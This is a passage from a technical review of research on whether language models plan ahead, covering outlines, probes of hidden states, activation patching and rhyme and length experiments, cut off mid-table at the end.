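The decision can still leave the title or summary referring to something the report doesn't contain. Nomad writes both from the outline, before it writes the sections. Jia and colleagues say this keeps the overall story consistent with the report's structure, but that holds only if the structure doesn't change. If the summary had mentioned the chart, the mention would have remained after the chart was dropped, because none of the steps listed after section writing revisits the summary. Nothing indicates that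 this happened in the example. Writing the summary after the sections would remove the risk.

### Revising the outline or introduction afterwards

It is safest to write a table of contents or outline, or at least check it, after writing the body. Chen and Bao (2026), in *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness*, describe a system that can do this. Its harness, the software around a model that stores its work and gives it tools, keeps a report as an outline, a set of chapters and the evidence for them, so that the system can update the report when new information appears.

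One model, the reporter, saves an outline, gathers the evidence for each chapter and writes the chapters. It also has a tool for revising the outline if it no longer suits the material. A program then assembles the saved parts into the final report. A second model reviews the report. It can fix small mistakes in a chapter, but it sends larger changes, such as adding or removing a section, back to the reporter.

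Under its instructions, the reviewer must correct the saved chapters and rerun the assembly program rather than edit the assembled report directly. This keeps the citations consistent with the reference list. A program could also build the contents page from the saved chapters, as LaTeX does for a human author.

Chen and Bao's score for outlines compares the headings of each report with those of the previous year's version. It doesn't measure whether the chapters cover the topics in their headings. On one set of research questions, the score for identical headings was 0.67 when the system kept updating the same report and 0.04 when it wrote a new report each year, on a scale where 1 means that all the headings are the same.

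The questions stayed the same, and the new reports had only an extra year of information to draw on, yet almost none of their headings had the same wording as before (0.04). A looser measure, which counts shared sequences of words, was still only 0.28. The question evidently leaves much of the outline open, at least in its wording, so the model is choosing one of many outlines it could have written.

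A model revising its own text needs to be told what to look for. In one of Song's baselines, the model criticised and revised its text twice without such guidance, and the average quality was the lowest of the seven on one scale and second lowest on the other. A better instruction would be to compare the promised sections with the delivered ones. If a checker finds every missing section and the model retries each one once, with the same 0.97 chance of success, the share of complete ten-section reports rises from 74 to about 99 per cent. If the checker finds only 80 per cent of the missing sections, the share rises to about 93 per cent.

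If the introduction to a flood report lists remedies but no section covers them, the model can write the missing section or delete "remedies" from the introduction. Either change fixes the mismatch, but deleting the word leaves the reader without the remedies. A tester should therefore keep the first version of the outline and record what the revision removed. If the user asked for the section, removing it from the table of contents shouldn't count as a repair.

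A promise written after the text it describes can also be wrong, since models can miscount even a list they have just written. A program should therefore count the sections, though it won't detect a section that has the right heading but the wrong content, such as the one on other branches.

### Why these results say little about planning in a single pass

A model that writes the introduction last can produce a perfect roadmap without having planned anything, because it only has to summarise sections already in its context.

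When a model writes an outline first, the body can match it simply because the model follows the outline. If a program also chooses the next heading, the program accounts for part of the match. A high score for any of these procedures is good for the reader, but it doesn't show that the model had a plan in its hidden states when it wrote the first line.

The outline is a slightly better place to look for planning. A model normally writes it from front to back, so it has to choose the first heading before the tenth exists. If the outline begins with "This report has ten sections", it raises the same question as other announced counts, but in a shorter text. The plan would have to reach perhaps a hundred tokens ahead instead of several thousand, and would need to contain only topics. A model could therefore plan outlines well without planning what the sections will say.

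Poor adherence to an outline doesn't rule out planning either. The novels departed from chapter plans that had been written out in full, so the failure was in carrying out the plans over a long text. A report written in a single pass could likewise drop its last section even if the model had a sound plan for that section when it wrote the table of contents.

The removal test could separate these possibilities better than an adherence score. A tester would have the model write reports on the same subjects without a contents page, then check whether they cover the topics listed in the original contents pages. The tester would need a baseline from reports on similar subjects, since "costs" and "staffing" could appear in a report on almost any public service.

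For the replacement test, the tester could swap two entries on a contents page, or replace one with another plausible topic, and see whether the body follows the altered page. In both tests, the judge would have to compare topics instead of exact headings, because two reports from the same system can cover similar topics under almost entirely different headings.

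## What hidden states reveal about text not yet written

The removal and replacement tests compare finished texts, but probes can be used to look for a plan before the model has written the text. Ait Hou and colleagues used a probe to recover the length of a list that was already in the prompt. To find a plan for the library memo, a probe would have to predict something about reasons the model hasn't written yet.

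### How to train a probe

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model has an estimate of a memo's length before it starts writing.

1. The tester collects several thousand requests and has the model answer each one.
2. For each request, the tester saves the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, along with the number of tokens in the finished answer.
3. A program fits the probe to most of these pairs, without changing the model itself.
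4. The tester checks the probe's predictions on the remaining requests.

The simplest probe is linear:

predicted length = *w* · *h* + *b*.

Here *h* is the hidden state, *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in *h*, and *b* is a constant. The program usually chooses *w* and *b* to minimize the squared errors. A probe can also be a small neural network, but a powerful probe might compute something that the model never did. For example, it could read the topic of the request from the hidden state and learn which topics lead to long answers. Even a linear probe can do this to some extent.

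A probe's score means little without a baseline. If 80 per cent of memos give three reasons, a probe that always predicts three will be right 80 per cent of the time. For lengths, the equivalent baseline always predicts the median. A more demanding baseline predicts the length from the wording of the request. The model computes the hidden state at the end of the prompt from the prompt alone, so anything a probe finds there is in principle predictable from the prompt. A good probe result is therefore interesting only if simpler predictors can't match it.

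A tester can also shuffle the lengths among the requests and retrain the probe. If the retrained probe predicts the real lengths just as well, the original probe's success did not come from the hidden states.

### Information that a model has but doesn't use

A probe can pass all these checks and still find information that doesn't affect the text. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave models the first line of a rhyming couplet, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and let them write the second. They trained linear probes to predict the last word of the second line, about eight tokens after the line break. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, the probes did clearly better at the line break than at the first token of the new line. But in ordinary text, probes that looked eight tokens ahead did no better than a baseline built on word frequencies.

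But when Ma and Rui replaced the hidden state at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B often switched to the new rhyme. The other models took the rhyme from "fright" itself. The hidden states at their line breaks may have contained the rhyme only because "fright" came just before.

The library memo could mislead a tester in the same way. The hidden state before "three" contains information about the request, probably including how broad the topic is. A probe could use this to predict how many good reasons the topic supports, even if the model writes "three" out of habit.

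Two studies therefore use stricter definitions of planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, require a representation inside the model to cause a later word or idea and to shape the text leading up to it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) has a similar requirement. In the memo, information about a third reason would have to help produce that reason and make the model write "three" instead of "two", and a probe alone can't show either effect.

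### Six attributes of a whole response

*Emergent Response Planning in LLM* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether small neural networks, called probes, could predict general features of a response from a model's hidden states at the end of the prompt. The study used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each in a base version and a version trained for chat.

| Attribute | What the probe predicts | Chance level |
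|---|---|---|
| Response length | Number of tokens | – |
| Reasoning steps | Number of labelled steps in a maths solution | – |
| Character choice | Which of four animals enters a story | 25% |
| Multiple-choice answer | Which of five options the model picks after an explanation | 20% |
| Answer confidence | Whether the model's answer is correct | 50% |
| Factual consistency | Whether the model judges a statement correctly | 50% |

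The paper presents its scores in charts, without exact figures in the text. The predicted lengths and numbers of steps correlated strongly with the real ones for the chat models and less strongly for the base models. On the other four attributes, the probes did better than chance for both chat and base models. They also kept some of their accuracy on a second dataset for each task, so they had not merely learned the quirks of one set of prompts.

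The number of reasoning steps is the closest of the six to a delivered count. The models had to label their steps "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on, and Dong and colleagues excluded answers with more than eight steps. But a maths problem largely determines how many steps it needs. In one of their examples, a farmer has 60 mango trees and 5 fewer than half as many coconut trees, and the model has to find the total. A reader can tell from the problem alone that this takes about three operations. The study has no baseline that predicts the number of steps from the problem's wording, so the strong correlation may mostly reflect the problem.

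The animals are better evidence of an early choice. One story begins with a car named Dependable, and nothing in that opening suggests the chatty parrot that the model introduced. This fits G. and Lindsey's finding that assistant models settle on a topic before the first word. But a forest setting might make an owl more likely, and comparison with chance doesn't account for that.

To get more examples, Dong and colleagues cut off responses at random points before the key information appeared and used the hidden states from those points. They included these examples in the test data as well as the training data, so some of the scores may reflect positions where the model had already written much of its response.

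Larger models gave better results within each of four model families, with models ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Size didn't explain the differences between families. This comparison covered only chat models and two of the six attributes, response length and the choice of animal.

For the animals and for answer confidence, Dong and colleagues also applied the probes at different points in the response. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that the model starts with an overview, then focuses on the next few words, and returns to the overview near the end. They also mention a simpler explanation for the late rise, which is that the text written by then gives clues. The dip could partly come from the probes' training data. If the cut-off points were mostly close to the key information, the probes would have been trained on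 few examples from the middle of a response.

The models were much worse than the probes at predicting the length of their answers. When base models were asked to estimate the number of tokens before answering, their estimates had almost no correlation with the lengths of the answers they had given earlier, and most chat models did only slightly better. The comparison favours the probes, which learned from many examples how hidden states correspond to token counts. Models have seen phrases like "three reasons" many times but rarely have to state a number of tokens, so the counts they announce may be more accurate than their length estimates.

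If these results carry over to essays, the hidden states of a model about to write "three reasons" should contain some information about the size of its answer, especially in large chat models.

### How much text remains

In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) studied length alone, with stronger baselines. They used linear probes on three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Five of their datasets contained natural-language questions, mostly maths and multiple-choice problems, and two were artificial counting tasks.

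A probe at the end of the prompt predicted the total length of the answer. On the natural-language datasets, its average error was 0.57 to 0.88 times that of always predicting the median length. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Prediction | Average error in tokens |
|---|---|
| The median length every time | 58.7 |
| From the length and vocabulary of the prompt | 50.5 |
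| From the hidden states, with a linear probe | 42.3 |
| From nine other answers to the same prompt | 34.8 |

The last row gives a rough limit on how well a predictor that sees only the prompt can do, because the model's answers to the same problem vary in length by chance.

The probe reduced the median's error by 16.4 tokens, and surface features of the prompt reduced it by half as much, 8.2. The other half of the probe's improvement doesn't necessarily reflect a plan, because the hidden states may well encode how many operations a problem needs. The surface baseline can't capture this because it counts words without regard to their order. A useful control would be to predict Llama's answer lengths from another model's hidden states. If that worked equally well, the information would be about the problem and not about what Llama was going to write.

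The probes did best when the prompt fixed the length. When Llama had to count down from a given number to zero, the probe's average error was 5 tokens, compared with 150 for always guessing the median. This is weak evidence of foresight, because the length could be worked out from the prompt.

A second probe predicted the number of tokens still to come at every point in the answer. Merzouk and colleagues compared it with a countdown that started from the first probe's estimate and subtracted one for each token. On the maths problems, the countdown had an average error of 44.0 tokens and the second probe 36.6. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the second probe was better by more than a token in 13 and worse by more than a token in five. The information about length therefore usually improves as the model writes, but the model makes any opening promise before this improvement.

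The estimate can also rise suddenly. Qwen3-4B sometimes writes "Wait" before it corrects itself. At 55 such tokens, the predicted remaining length rose by 72.8 tokens on average, whereas it fell by 0.7 at comparable positions without a correction. In one answer it jumped from 71 to 277, although about 800 tokens remained. The rise could mean that the hidden states reflect the extra work ahead. But the probe may have learned only that long passages tend to follow "Wait", and the comparison doesn't rule this out.

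A tester could measure the same change in predicted length at an announced count. Suppose the model gives both "two" and "three" a reasonable probability, and the program draws one at random. If the hidden states already favoured a three-reason memo, drawing "three" should barely change the probe's prediction, but drawing "two" should lower it. As with "Wait", the tester would have to check that the probe wasn't just reacting to the word.

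Merzouk and colleagues then tried to change the length of Llama's answers to the maths problems. They took the direction in the hidden states that the probe associated with longer answers, and added or subtracted varying amounts of it at one layer while the model wrote. At layer 24, the average answer was 155 tokens long with the strongest subtraction they highlight, 227 with no change and 283 with the strongest addition. The length changed steadily between these extremes.

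The researchers chose that layer and range after trying three layers, and the other two gave erratic results. At layer 16, a modest addition made two-thirds of the answers run to the 1,024-token limit. They didn't test random directions for comparison, so other changes to the hidden states might affect length too. They also didn't check whether the answers stayed correct. Most importantly, the result shows that the direction can change the length, but not that the model relies on it when nobody interferes, so they avoid the word "plan" for their results.

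When a model is about to write "three reasons", its hidden states probably contain a rough, readable estimate of how much it will write. That estimate only loosely constrains the number of reasons, since a 240-token memo could consist of two reasons of 120 tokens or four of 60.

### The next paragraph and the whole outline

A length or a choice between four animals is much less information than the content of three reasons. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *ParaScopes*, tried to recover much more by reconstructing the next paragraph from the hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B at the paragraph break before it.

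Two methods produce text from a model's hidden states. The continuation method copies the hidden states into a new run of the same model, gives it no other text, and lets it write. The autoencoder method uses a linear map to convert the hidden states into a vector that SONAR, a separate system, can decode into text.

In one example, the real paragraph advised readers to understand their migraine triggers. The autoencoder method also produced advice about migraines, while the continuation method produced advice about sleep. In another, the real paragraph described a 2015 poetry conference in Toronto. The autoencoder method described a 2019 poetry conference in Cologne, and the continuation method described a conference but left the year, place and subject blank.

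For comparison, Pochinkov and colleagues also had the model guess the rest of the real paragraph from only its first few tokens. They scored how similar each text was to the real one, with 1 as a perfect match. The continuation method averaged 0.43 and the autoencoder method 0.55, compared with 0.50 for a guess from the first five tokens. Text generated with no context scored 0.20, and text regenerated with the full context scored 0.82.

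In a judge model's ratings, the autoencoder method at least matched the general area of the subject 76 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for a guess from ten tokens. But it reached a moderate match in details only 3 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the continuation method and 17 per cent for a guess from five tokens.

The hidden states at a paragraph break are thus about as informative about the next paragraph as its first 5 to 10 tokens. This doesn't mean that the model has already chosen those tokens. Some of the information may simply reflect the earlier text, since an article about migraines will usually continue to be about migraines, and the guesses from a few tokens were made without the earlier text. A fairer baseline would use a different paragraph from the same article.

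The same study tried to recover an outline of the whole response from the hidden states at the end of the prompt. Another model had summarised each finished response in up to five points, and the autoencoder method tried to reproduce that summary. Its outlines matched at least the general subject area 54 per cent of the time, although the prompts already gave the title and topics. They matched at least minimal details 24 per cent of the time, whereas both methods matched such details for more than half of the paragraphs. For one outline about student loans, the method produced the phrase "Increased Expenditure" repeated more than a dozen times.

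The poor outlines could mean that this small model doesn't plan a whole response. They could also come from the decoding, since a linear map may miss the relevant information and SONAR may handle outlines badly. Pochinkov and colleagues lean towards a lack of planning because of another experiment, in which Gemma-2-9B wrote two paragraphs on different topics. They applied the continuation method at each token around the break and compared the results with the second paragraph. Across 20 pairs of topics, the similarity was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it.

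The model seems to prepare a paragraph only on reaching it, much as Roeser and Torrance describe people preparing their next words "just in time". When Pochinkov and colleagues replaced a token five places before the real paragraph break with an artificial break, the similarity at that position was already 0.45. The break may therefore trigger the preparation, though they found that it doesn't always.

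The model may have stored information about the second paragraph before the paragraph break, even if there is a sharp change at the break. The method copies the hidden states from one token at a time, while the model can draw on every earlier position, including the prompt. The method would therefore miss information stored at any other token.

For the library memo, these results suggest that when the model writes "three", its hidden states contain the subject but not the content of the third reason, which the model works out shortly before writing it. This would easily explain padding, since the model would have announced a third reason without checking that there was a good one. However, *ParaScopes* doesn't test whether the hidden states contain the number of points. Its prompts specified an approximate length, and its outlines had at most five points whatever the response contained.

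### How far ahead, and how many alternatives

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, object to probes because their scores mix what the hidden states contain with what the probe manages to learn. They use a network that compresses groups of hidden states into a limited set of codes. The network learns to reconstruct the hidden states and never has to predict a later word. They then measure the mutual information between the code for the prompt, *A*, and the code for a later token, *B*:

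*I*(*A*; *B*) = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log [*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))], summed over all pairs of codes.

The result is zero if knowing the prompt's code doesn't help to guess the later code. This method avoids some of the problems with probes, but it can't show that the model uses the shared information.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained small models, the size of the smallest GPT-3, on one task at a time. When a model continued sentences from an artificial grammar, the information about later tokens faded quickly, to about a fifth of its initial value by the tenth token after the first. It faded less when a model found a route through a network. The prompt listed the connections in random order, and the model wrote a route such as "1 11 8 2" from a fixed start to a fixed goal. On these short routes, the prompt's code contained more information about the second intermediate stop than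 about the first. The researchers suggest that the model may be working backwards from the goal.

Researchers also tested whether models retain information about answers they don't give. Each puzzle had two correct routes and a decoy, and the three shared no intermediate stops. In the puzzles that a normally trained model solved, its encoding of the prompt shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct route as with the decoy. On longer routes, the ratio fell to 1.45.

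If larger models behave similarly, how far ahead a model has planned when it writes "three reasons" should depend on how much planning the task requires. A route fails if its first step leads to a dead end, so training strongly rewards looking ahead. An essay requires less planning, because a model that runs out of good reasons can usually produce a weak one, and this would favour planning only a short way ahead in most essays. But these models were tiny and specialised, and the tests of how far ahead they planned didn't include ordinary prose.

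The result on unused routes also suggests that a model might have information about both a two-reason memo and a three-reason one before it writes a number. A probe that outputs a single number would hide this, so a better probe would give a probability for each count.

### Probing an announced count

No published study appears to have trained a probe on an announced count. The work on labelled maths steps comes closest, but the models didn't announce how many steps they would take. Other studies probe for the count of items already in the text. Dai and Fan, for instance, recovered the running count of symbols in a prompt from the hidden states of six open-weight models. A running count could help a model stop after its third reason, but it doesn't predict whether that reason will be good.

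*LARFT* (2026), a study of how models follow length instructions, probes for the final length of a response at the first and last generated tokens. A probe at the last token can succeed if the model has kept track of how much it wrote, but that can't explain success at the first token. *LARFT* therefore treats a high correlation at the first token as a sign that the model has already settled on a length. This conclusion would be better supported if the probe also predicted length more accurately than a prediction based on the prompt's wording.

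A probe on the hidden state just before an announced number could predict that number fairly well even if the model had no information about the reasons it would go on to list, because that state determines the probabilities of "two", "three" and "four". To test for such information, the probe needs to predict something about the body that the number doesn't settle.

A tester could use only memos that announce three reasons, have a judge mark whether the third is sound or padding, and train a probe to predict the verdict from the hidden state just before "three". Since every memo announces the same number, the probe can't use the number to predict the verdict. The tester should choose requests for which both "two" and "three" are reasonably likely. The probe's accuracy should then be compared with that of a prediction from the wording of the request and that of a probe on another model's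 hidden states.

If the probe did clearly better than both baselines, the hidden states would have contained information about the third reason before the model announced three reasons. The tester could then check whether the model gave "three" a lower probability when the probe predicted that the third reason would be padding. If it didn't, the information was probably present but didn't affect the announced number.

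## Interventions that change the length or direction of what follows

To find out whether the information in a model's hidden states affects what it writes, a tester has to change the hidden states while the model runs and see whether the text changes.

### Activation patching

The usual method is activation patching, which replaces hidden states in one run with those from another. Suppose a tester has two copies of the library memo that are identical except that one announces "two reasons" and the other "three reasons".

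1. The tester runs the model on the "two" memo and saves the hidden state at one token, such as "reasons", in one layer.
2. The tester runs the model on the "three" memo. When the computation reaches the same token and layer, a program overwrites the hidden state with the saved one.
3. The model continues from there, so later layers and tokens can draw on the replacement.
4. The tester compares the result with an ordinary run on the "three" memo.

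If the patched model stops after two reasons, the saved state was enough to change the length of the list. The tester can repeat this for each layer to find out where the model uses the information. Attention heads, which are components within each layer, copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. If heads in layer 18 copy the number from the word "reasons", replacing the state in layer 10 will change the list, but replacing it in layer 25 won't, because the number has already been copied.

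Overwriting a hidden state might also simply disrupt the model. Ma and Rui checked for this in their rhyming experiments by inserting a vector of zeros or a state from an unrelated sentence about the weather. These produced the new rhyme rarely, if at all. For one pair of lines, a state from a line with the new rhyme produced it in up to 96 per cent of Gemma-3-27B's completions.

A successful patch gives much better evidence than a probe does. But the model may not rely on the same information when nobody intervenes, a caveat that also applies to Merzouk and colleagues' changes to answer lengths.

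### How a model counts down to a requested length

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, used patching to study how Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct keeps to a requested length. A typical request was for a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". The model almost always hit targets of up to ten words. Its errors grew slowly for longer targets, with a median error of less than four words at a target of 24.

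To find where the model stores the target length, researchers used pairs of requests for sentences with the same final word but different lengths. For example, one request might ask for six words ending in "telescope" and the other for ten, and the model might begin both sentences with the same five words. The researchers cut off the ten-word sentence after those five words and inserted hidden states from the six-word request. If "telescope" then became a likely sixth word, the inserted states had carried the shorter target.

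The number in "10-word" is one token and "-word" is the next. Patching at "-word" began to work at around layer 4, so the model had apparently copied the length from the number to that token by then. After layer 18 of the model's 80, patching there had almost no effect on the sentence, though later layers could still contain the length at that token.

Something in layer 18 therefore had to be reading the length. Dunefsky and colleagues measured how much each attention head in that layer contributed from "-word" to each later token, and only three contributed noticeably. One was most active fairly early in the sentence, another from the middle onwards, and the third right at the end. Their combined output rose smoothly and peaked just before the target length, whatever that length was. A later layer could use this signal to determine how much of the sentence was left.

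The evidence for the storage place is stronger than the evidence for the three heads, which Dunefsky and colleagues identified by the size of their outputs rather than by switching them off. The experiment also used only pairs of sentences that began with the same words, so it excluded cases in which the model had adapted the opening to the length, where a plan for the whole sentence would be most visible.

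The model can also infer a target length that the prompt doesn't state. In another experiment, each prompt contained two random strings of equal length, followed by a third string for the model to continue. When Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the hidden states at the closing marks of the first two strings with states from a prompt with shorter strings, the model predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. It had evidently stored each string's length at its closing mark. Its representations of these lengths also resembled its representation of a requested number of words.

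### The line-break mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The countdown in Llama resembles a mechanism that Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku (*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, 2025). They studied text with a fixed maximum line width, as in old emails and court rulings. The model has to predict where each line will break, although its input is a sequence of tokens with no visual layout.

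In one example, the lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current line has reached 42. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model has to start a new line. To do this, it

1. counts the characters since the last line break,
2. estimates the maximum width from the earlier lines,
3. compares the two to find how many characters are left, and
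4. checks whether the word it is about to write will fit.

Several attention heads make the comparison, and each responds most strongly at a different distance from the end of the line. One head is not enough because it can give similar outputs for different distances. For example, one of the heads could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17.

Gurnee and colleagues confirmed that the model uses its character count. When they replaced the part of the hidden states that represented 42 characters with the average for another count, the model changed its prediction about the line break. Removing the same part while the model processed ordinary text damaged its predictions of line breaks but had little effect on its predictions of other tokens.

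Llama's heads make a similar comparison. An attention head reads most from the earlier tokens whose vectors best match a vector at the current token. In two of the three countdown heads, the match was closest when the current position in a string roughly equaled the stored length. The third head showed the same pattern, slightly shifted. Dunefsky and colleagues conclude that the mechanism is shared across models. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from only two models, and two of the researchers worked on both studies.

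### A target announced in the response

Dunefsky and colleagues then looked for the countdown in ordinary text. They built probes from the output of layer 18 near the end of the fixed-length sentences, and ran them on 10,000 text samples and 5,000 chatbot conversations. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, labelled the passages where the probes responded strongly, and the researchers selected interesting ones by hand, including tweets quoted in news articles, DNA sequences, table cells and haikus.

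In the study's closest example of an announced count, the user did not say how many coin tosses to produce. The response stated a number, then gave the results as a string of Hs and Ts, and the probe responded as the string approached that length. The countdown can apparently take its target from a number that a model has just written, which would be necessary for a model to match a count it had announced.

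This is still a single example in which nobody changed the number or the hidden states. Llama was also only reading the response, which came from an older dataset of chats with other models. And coin tosses are unusually easy to supply. A model that announces 20 tosses can always add another H or T that is as good as the first, but if it announces three reasons to open the library, there may not be a third.

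The countdown explains how a model could keep to a number, but not how it chose that number. In every case, the model already had a target from the user, the surrounding text, general knowledge or the response itself. A good countdown would help a model give three reasons even if it had written "three" only out of habit. The line-break mechanism checks whether the next word fits on the line, but nobody has reported a similar check for whether there is another good reason to give.

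None of the examples is a list of arguments or sections, but the researchers picked them by hand, so the countdown could still operate in such lists. However, it measures distance in words, characters or tokens, and a list of three reasons has no fixed length in any of these units. The model might instead rely on labels such as "First" and "Second", or on a separate mechanism that counts items.

Patching could test this. A tester could write two memos with the same first and second reasons, one announcing "two reasons" and the other "three", then insert the hidden states at "two reasons" into the memo that announces three. The tester would measure how this changes the probabilities of "Third" and of a closing sentence after the second reason. This would be a version of the replacement test that leaves the visible number unchanged. If "Third" became much less likely, the model would be taking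 the count from the hidden states at the announcement, though this would explain only why the text conforms to the announced number.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The best-known evidence that a model can choose something in advance comes from an experiment on rhyme. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

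Lindsey and colleagues tested whether the model planned its rhyme in advance or looked for one only at the end of the line. They broke the model's computations down into millions of features, components that often correspond to a recognisable word or idea. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

They then changed these features. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model tended to end the line with "habit" and wrote a different line to get there: "His hunger was a powerful habit." The new line dropped "like", which had set up the comparison with the planned rabbit. Suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" while adding a feature for "green" changed the ending only if they did it at the line break.

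In a random sample of 25 poems, researchers added features for either "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the added word 70 per cent of the time. It did so even when the word didn't rhyme. After "There once was a bot named Claude, / Whose responses were never flawed", it continued with "who tried to be helpful and green". The line led up to the added word but was contrived, much like a weak reason that a model adds to reach a promised number.

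Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. They present their case studies as proof that a mechanism exists in certain contexts, not as an estimate of how common it is.

A model can complete this couplet without planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* gave the same first line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, which wrote, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The study looked for a feature that pointed to a later word. Suppressing the feature had to remove that word and change both the next word and at least one word in between. No feature met these conditions. Features for "habit" affected the text only when the model was about to write that word, so the model seems to have chosen the rhyme only at that point.

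The same model did sometimes plan when it wrote computer code. In one task, it had to calculate a tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid, and used the formula

*n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6.

A feature pointing to the "2" in the formula was active before the model wrote the opening bracket. Suppressing it made the model switch from the formula to a different method, which gave wrong answers. This changed the direction of the whole solution, although suppressing "2" may also have damaged the model's handling of the problem more generally. On similar tasks, the model sometimes showed no planning, so a finding about one text is weak evidence about another, even for the same model.

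### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen define forward planning as causing a later word or idea, and backward planning as shaping the text that leads up to it.

Their example of the difference is "The capital of Texas is Austin". The model might represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin". This would be forward planning only, because the representation probably has no effect on "is", which the model could predict without knowing the capital.

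A planned count needs both. One of Hanna and Ameisen's tasks has almost the same structure as announcing a count. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "a" or "an" before it writes "accountant", just as it has to choose "two" or "three" before it writes the reasons.

In tests of the Qwen-3 family, the two smallest models always wrote "a". Larger models did better, and the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it. Its hidden states contained features for words like "accountant" before it chose the article. Suppressing such features made models less likely to write "an" correctly, and strengthening them corrected many errors.

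Both changes mattered mainly when the right answer was "an". English uses "a" much more often, so the models could get most of the "a" cases right by default. If "three" is a similar default for the number of reasons, announcements of "two" or "five" may reveal the most about planning. The effect of a plan could look very small when averaged over all announcements.

A related task required models to choose "is" or "are" before giving the answer to an arithmetic problem, as in "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could compute the answer but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". A model could likewise announce "three" reasons despite having the information that only two were good.

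These tasks require the model to look only about a word ahead. The results were weaker on couplets. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another rhyme. The 14-billion-parameter model then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. This is reasonable evidence of forward planning, because the model rhymed correctly only about 60 per cent of the time without the intervention.

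The intervention also changed words earlier in the line, but the new words didn't clearly prepare for the new rhyme. When Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word and steered the model towards the new rhyme, it was about as likely to produce that rhyme after the original wording as after the changed wording. The model usually seems to write most of the line with little planning, detect that the end is near, and then retrieve the rhyme from the first line. In a small minority of couplets, larger models did seem to prepare a short phrase, such as "in the night".

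### Disagreement about how common planning is

*What's the plan?* reaches a more positive conclusion from 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It uses steering, which adds a vector to a hidden state instead of replacing the state. The vector is based on the difference between the average hidden states for two groups of lines, such as lines rhyming with "sing" and lines rhyming with "light". In one example, steering changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

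The study then tested whether the second line prepared for its rhyme. It took lines that models had written without steering, removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model supply a new last word. In every model, the new word fitted the original rhyme more often than chance. The words before it must therefore have made that rhyme more likely.

This is evidence of backward planning, but not necessarily over a whole line. Because the test removes only the last word, it would count a line as planned even if the model settled on "in the night" just before the end. The test compares the intended rhyme with other rhymes, whereas Hanna and Ameisen compared the original wording with the wording after steering.

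What an intervention shows also depends on where it works. If changing the last word of the first line changes the rhyme, the model may only be looking back at that word when it produces the rhyme. If an intervention at the line break changes the rhyme, that is better evidence that the model has already prepared the rhyme for the next line.

Ma and Rui compared patching at these two places in 14 models from three families. Only Gemma-3-27B often switched rhymes when they patched the line break. The table shows how often four of these models rhymed with the ending of the inserted line, such as "fear" instead of "fright", when the patch covered all layers at once.

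| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

None of the ten models left out of the table produced the new rhyme more than 7 per cent of the time after patching at the line break. In Gemma-3-27B, the information moved from the last word to the line break at around layer 30 of 62. Ma and Rui traced most of the transfer to five attention heads. When they inserted only what these heads carried over from the last word, the model produced the new rhyme 57 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent when they replaced the whole hidden state in the best layer.

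The experiment used only five pairs of lines, with 20 completions for each, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is far too large to be explained by the small sample, and steering produced the same pattern in the largest model of each family. Size alone can't explain the gap, since Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B. Ma and Rui's result supports forward planning in Gemma-3-27B, but they scored only the final rhyme, so it doesn't show that the earlier words in the model's lines prepared for the rhyme.

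The other models may be a better guide to how opening promises work. They looked back at "fright" to find the rhyme, and a model that has written "three reasons" or a table of contents can look back at it in the same way. Looking back makes a promise easier to keep, but it can't help the model choose the promise, because the model hasn't written it yet.

### The paragraph-break experiment

An early attempt to study longer plans used paragraph breaks. In *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*, Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues (2024) had Gemma 2 9B write a paragraph on each of two topics. They then copied the hidden states at the blank line between the paragraphs into a new run whose prompt contained little more than a blank line. This was an early form of the continuation method that Pochinkov and colleagues later used in *ParaScopes*.

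They compared the meaning of the resulting paragraph with that of the original second paragraph. A distance of 0 would mean the closest match the measure allows.

| What the model received | Average distance from the original paragraph |
|---|---|
| A blank line only | 0.97 |
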